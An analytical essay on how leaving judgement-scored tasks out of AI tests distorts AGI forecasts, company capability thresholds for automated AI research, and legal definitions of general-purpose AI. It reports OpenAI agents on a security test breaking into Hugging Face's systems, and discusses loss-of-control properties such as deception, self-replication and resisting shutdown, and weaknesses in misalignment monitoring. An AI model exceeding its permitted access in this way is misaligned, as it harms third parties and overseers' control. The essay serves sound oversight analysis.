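Removing a requirement from a test of general ability can never delay the date a system passes it. If AI lags on tasks scored by judgement, a system will pass the restricted test before the full one, and people who take the first pass as evidence of general ability will reach that conclusion too early. METR's November update suggests that AI does lag on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they come from the organisation whose chart people most often use to argue that AGI is close.

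A restricted question can also produce a date that is too late if it replaces the judged tasks with a checkable one that matters little. The Atari game may have had this effect on Metaculus's weak question. A forecaster who adds 30 months to correct for the lag on judged tasks can also get a date that is too late if performance on those tasks is catching up.

Recent experience is a reason not to add too much time to forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Cotra's median guess in January was that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In November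 the longest horizon was about a work week. These records are stronger evidence about checkable tasks than about judged ones, because nobody can tell that a prediction was too slow without scoring it.

AI could change the world through checkable work alone, before it meets any broad definition of AGI. Newsroom America mentions a METR study, also from November 2026, according to which AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. It may be doing so while the best models still can't design an evaluation that METR wants to use. Someone who plans only around the date of broadly defined AGI could therefore prepare too late for the effects they were worried about.

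Exclusion also hides progress on the judged tasks themselves. If nobody scores them, AI can get better at them for years without the improvement appearing in any forecast, and the moment when it becomes good enough will look like a sudden jump. A pass mark can hide progress in the same way, as it did while models were slowly getting closer to reproducing the 2018 debate experiment. METR's result for evaluation design has this weakness. If no design is useful this year or next, a forecaster can't tell whether the models are getting closer to a useful one or making no progress.

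METR's staff could instead rate how good each design is and repeat this with every new generation of models. Slow progress would take time to detect. A model's overall score on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, has a standard error of 1 to 3.5 points, so two models' scores have to differ by about 3 to 10 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If scores on judged tasks rose by 5 points a year, a tester would need between seven months and two years to be fairly sure of the increase.

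## What exclusion does to safety thresholds in company policies

An AI company that overlooks AI's progress on judged tasks could release a dangerous model with too little protection, because the safeguards it has promised take effect only once it notices that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the higher one, Critical, also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

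Anthropic's policy used to work much the same way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the first version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside review is required if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has cut important information from its public risk report. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

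### How the companies word the threshold for automated research

The threshold for automating AI research gets special attention because an AI that speeds up AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

| Policy | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
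| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Google's internal safety councils |

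Each threshold describes a job or an effect in the world rather than a test score, so as worded, none excludes tasks without agreed scoring. To replace all of Anthropic's research scientists, an AI would also have to replace the people who choose the projects. OpenAI's High threshold is less demanding, because an engineering assistant can leave that choice to the researcher.

Wording of this kind is hard to apply. Anthropic has revised its threshold twice since February, and admits in its notes on the July version that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether it should count if AI tools made research much faster but something else slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it should not. To meet the second condition, progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the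 fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of such models. In its November study, METR reported that AI may be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. Even if that figure is right, it wouldn't settle whether the condition is met, because a doubling compared with a world without AI tools is only part of what the condition requires.

Ease of measurement still affects which dangers the companies look for. Anthropic's threshold covers research on energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Dangers that don't qualify, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, may go on a list for further research. This makes some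 sense, because a threshold has no effect if nobody can tell when a model crosses it, but a serious danger can also be hard to measure.

### What the companies do when the tests run out

OpenAI starts with automatic tests, each of which has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have crossed the real threshold. It can add what it calls deep dives, such as attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, considers all the evidence. An automatic score can't prove that a model is dangerous, but if a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude without further evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability.

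OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how this works for self-improvement. OpenAI had replaced two earlier tests because models were close to the maximum score on one and the other contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. A program can largely score the results of all five new tests. The most realistic uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which experienced researchers had taken hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05 percent), below the indicative threshold for High.

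The test leaves out much of what a research engineer does. In another of the five, the model speeds up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI acknowledges that this doesn't show it could design and run training at full scale. None of the five tests whether the model can judge which experiments are worth running, though in one it can choose the data and methods for improving a small model. It is also unclear how well a single engineer would do on the debugging test. OpenAI's researchers had fixed all 41 bugs between them, but a mid-career engineer working alone might well fix fewer than 32.

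Five days after the system card appeared, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI says its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If each of those days were as good as an engineer's, every researcher would have the equivalent of three assistants, which is well above the High threshold. They may not be, because an agent's day can include a lot of routine work that OpenAI would never have hired anyone to do. Still, the threshold concerns how much the model helps researchers, and 41 bugs seem a narrow basis for deciding that. OpenAI could study this more directly by comparing similar projects done with and without the model.

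In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. By February 2026, it had to rely heavily on the opinions of its staff. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had saturated most of the company's automatic tests of AI research. The threshold then in force concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross it mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could make the model a full replacement for such a researcher within three months.

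The survey is a weak measurement. Even if the 16 were a random sample, as many as one in six of their colleagues could disagree. The survey also relies on forecasts from employees, who may have different ideas of what an entry-level researcher does. But people who work with a model see it misunderstand instructions, pursue dull ideas and fail to notice that a result makes no sense. The survey therefore covers the judged tasks that the automatic tests omit, though less reliably.

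Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

OpenAI needed experts even in computer security, where an attack on a test system either works or doesn't. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts examine how Astra performed against a well-protected browser and operating system, where the model found and exploited unknown flaws.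 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

The system card also describes tests by Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, up from 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both sets of results could be right, since the targets differed. However, the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which are hardened enough. People who agree on the result of every attack can therefore still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

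### Employees as judges of their own products

When a decision depends on judgement, the interests of the people judging can affect it. If employees conclude that a model is below a threshold, their company can avoid costly safeguards, and many of them own shares in the company. Even an honest employee who wants to release a model next week can give more weight to its failures than to its successes.

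*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that companies with a large commercial interest in continuing should not certify themselves. It notes that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked danger without an outside evaluator, while government institutes and private laboratories had tested the model's biological and cyber abilities. The essay calls for independent bodies to decide when a model crosses a threshold, and asks what would distinguish a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's systems, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

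The same problem came up in July 2026, after OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (Fortune, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether the incident met the threshold, so outsiders could only argue about the wording.

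The companies reply that insiders know the models best and that others check their decisions. At least 200 Anthropic employees see each risk report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic calls outside review an experiment. It comes close to conceding the objection when it says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

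OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for independent expert opinions, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, the company has also begun hosting assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to evaluate the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring. That is not quite the same as deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI can also point to the Astra decision, in which it delayed parts of the model's development after its own staff reached an inconvenient conclusion. A company can benefit from announcing that its model is uniquely powerful, but delaying development is still expensive.

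METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

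Anthropic's policy allows the case for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the danger is merely plausible. But such a case is only as good as the measurements of what the models can do. If those measurements leave out planning or judgement about people, they may overstate the models' limitations. The case also weakens as models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve enough to compensate.

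### Thresholds that fire too early or too late

Replacing judgement with a fixed score would leave less room for self-interest. The essay on OpenAI's red line suggests using METR's time horizon as a trigger. Anyone could then check whether a model had passed a threshold of, say, one working month. But this would be a restricted measure, and it could fail in two ways.

A threshold that excludes tasks without agreed scoring could be crossed too early if AI is weak at the parts of the dangerous work that need human judgment to score. A model might fix bugs and speed up code better than any engineer but choose experiments so badly that the laboratory still needs as many researchers as before. If saturating the automatically scored tests had counted as crossing Anthropic's threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have crossed it in February 2026, when none of the 16 employees asked thought it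 could soon replace even a beginner.

An early alarm is better than a late one, but it can trigger safeguards that a model doesn't need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it needs. A company that takes on such burdens several times for models that turn out to be harmless will be tempted to raise the threshold, and its competitors may never adopt it at all.

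The measure could trigger a safety threshold too late if the danger comes from skills it leaves out, such as persuasion. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The current version drops persuasion. OpenAI argues that the problem needs society-wide solutions and doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that needing help from society doesn't excuse the company from doing its part.

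OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework for reasons other than the difficulty of scoring it. Some persuasion is fairly easy to score, since testers can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation. Testing whether a model could talk an official into a disastrous decision, without harming anyone, is much harder. A model could become extraordinarily persuasive without crossing any threshold in OpenAI's framework, unless the skill also made it better at something the company tracks, such as cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's framework does include a threshold for harmful manipulation.

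Leaving research judgement out of tests could also delay the discovery that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Suppose half of a laboratory's experiments lead nowhere and a new model can predict which ones. The laboratory could then make progress about twice as fast, but a test made of programming problems would show no change if the model writes code no better than the last one.

For AI research, an early alarm looks more likely at present, because models are usually stronger at checkable tasks. But an early alarm can lead to a late one. The automatic tests indicate that a threshold has been crossed, the company decides with good reason that they are wrong, and it stops paying attention to them. If the models' judgement then improves, the tests can't detect it, because scores are already at their maximum. The company then depends on its staff noticing a gradual change in models they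 use every day, which is a good reason to start scoring judged tasks before scores on the automatic tests reach their maximum.

A threshold based on real-world effects avoids the problem of exclusion, since faster progress reflects every skill that contributes to it. However, such a threshold is met only after the effect has occurred. OpenAI calls the fivefold acceleration in its Critical threshold a "lagging indicator". The acceleration has to last for several months before it counts, and by then the danger has arrived. Anthropic tries to get around this by counting a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes, but this makes the threshold depend on judgement again.

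### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Showing that a model is dangerous requires different evidence from showing that it is safe. A test used to show danger needs few false alarms, while a test used to show safety must miss very few dangerous models.

A restricted test can rule out a dangerous capability if it measures a skill that the capability requires. An AI that can't find bugs in research code can't replace a team of AI researchers, however good its taste in experiments, so a very low score on a debugging test is enough to rule out that danger. This is the best argument for OpenAI's rule that a model below the indicative thresholds may need no further study. The argument no longer applies when models pass the test, because passing shows only that they have one of the necessary skills. It also depends on where the threshold is set. A score of 5 percent on the debugging test would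 be reassuring, but 78 percent is much less so, since a research assistant can be very useful while failing on about a fifth of the hardest bugs. For persuasion, there may be no checkable skill that a dangerous model must have.

An example with invented figures shows how much a clear result is worth. Suppose that 10 percent of new models are dangerous. A company can use a checkable test alone, which catches 70 percent of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the safe ones. Or it can also sound the alarm whenever a panel of experts is worried, which catches 90 percent but raises false alarms for 20 percent. For every 1,000 models:

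| | Checkable test alone | Test plus experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous models caught | 70 | 90 |
| Dangerous models missed | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 180 |
| Safe models cleared | 810 | 720 |
| Risk after a clear result | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Risk after an alarm | 44% | 33% |

The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is the number of dangerous models the company misses divided by the total number it clears. This is 30 ÷ 840, or about 3.6%, for the test alone and 10 ÷ 730, or about 1.4%, with the experts. Even rather unreliable experts can therefore help rule out danger, although a flagged model is slightly less likely to be dangerous when they are included.

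The experts flag 110 models that a restricted measure would let through, of which 20 are dangerous and 90 are safe. Leaving aside what the experts cost, consulting them is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems certain for a catastrophe, but it might not be true when the harm is modest and the safeguard is very expensive.

A clear result also becomes less reassuring as models improve, even if the test stays equally good. If half of new models were dangerous, the risk after a clear result would be 25 percent with the test alone and 11 percent with the experts. A company should therefore be less reassured by a clear result now than it was two years ago.

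In reality, nobody knows these percentages. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, testers would need a collection of models they know to be dangerous. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined a related difficulty by rating the quality of 19 studies of properties that could lead to people losing control of AI, such as strategic deception, self-replication and persuasion. No study was good enough to support a strong conclusion that a model had one of these properties, and only one supported a strong conclusion that models lacked one, which was awareness of their own situation.

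The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about current ones. The evidence was judged weak mostly because the studies had flaws, such as artificial settings, and seldom because the results were reassuring. Uuk and colleagues add that for the most dangerous properties, a fully realistic test may be impossible to run responsibly. A company that treats a lack of evidence for a dangerous capability as proof that the model lacks it has ruled out a danger it never properly tested.

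OpenAI kept the two questions separate when it assessed Astra's cyber abilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. It did not yet claim that the model had, but it tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, the model would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

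### Laws that depend on generality

Some governments also need to decide whether an AI is general, though for a different purpose. The EU's AI Act places duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't require agreed scoring or human-level performance.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines classify models as general-purpose mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Companies can estimate the number of operations without testing the model. The Commission allows exceptions, such as a model that used this much computing but can only transcribe speech, so someone still has to consider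 what the model can do.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that could create risks for society as a whole, and it places further duties on the model's maker. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can extend the designation to models below the threshold, partly on the basis of benchmark results. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, likewise covers models that are general and exceed a computing threshold, in its case 10²⁶ operations.

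Leaving out judged tasks does little harm to a rule of this kind, because the rule is about how many kinds of tasks a model can do, not how well it does them. A chatbot that writes clumsy condolences still counts as able to write them. The rule's weakness is that the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to ability. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for that.

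Uuk and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. Harmful manipulation is another, so a company that follows the code must examine persuasion even if its own policy omits it.

OpenAI has proposed using another automatic score to help decide when developers need stronger safeguards. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, called for shared standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, one measure for deciding when a model reaches a limit would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and different laboratories should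 get the same number if they use the same text and method. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task without improving its predictions, and a good prediction of the next word in a research plan doesn't show that the plan is worth carrying out. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and has not yet said where the limits should be.
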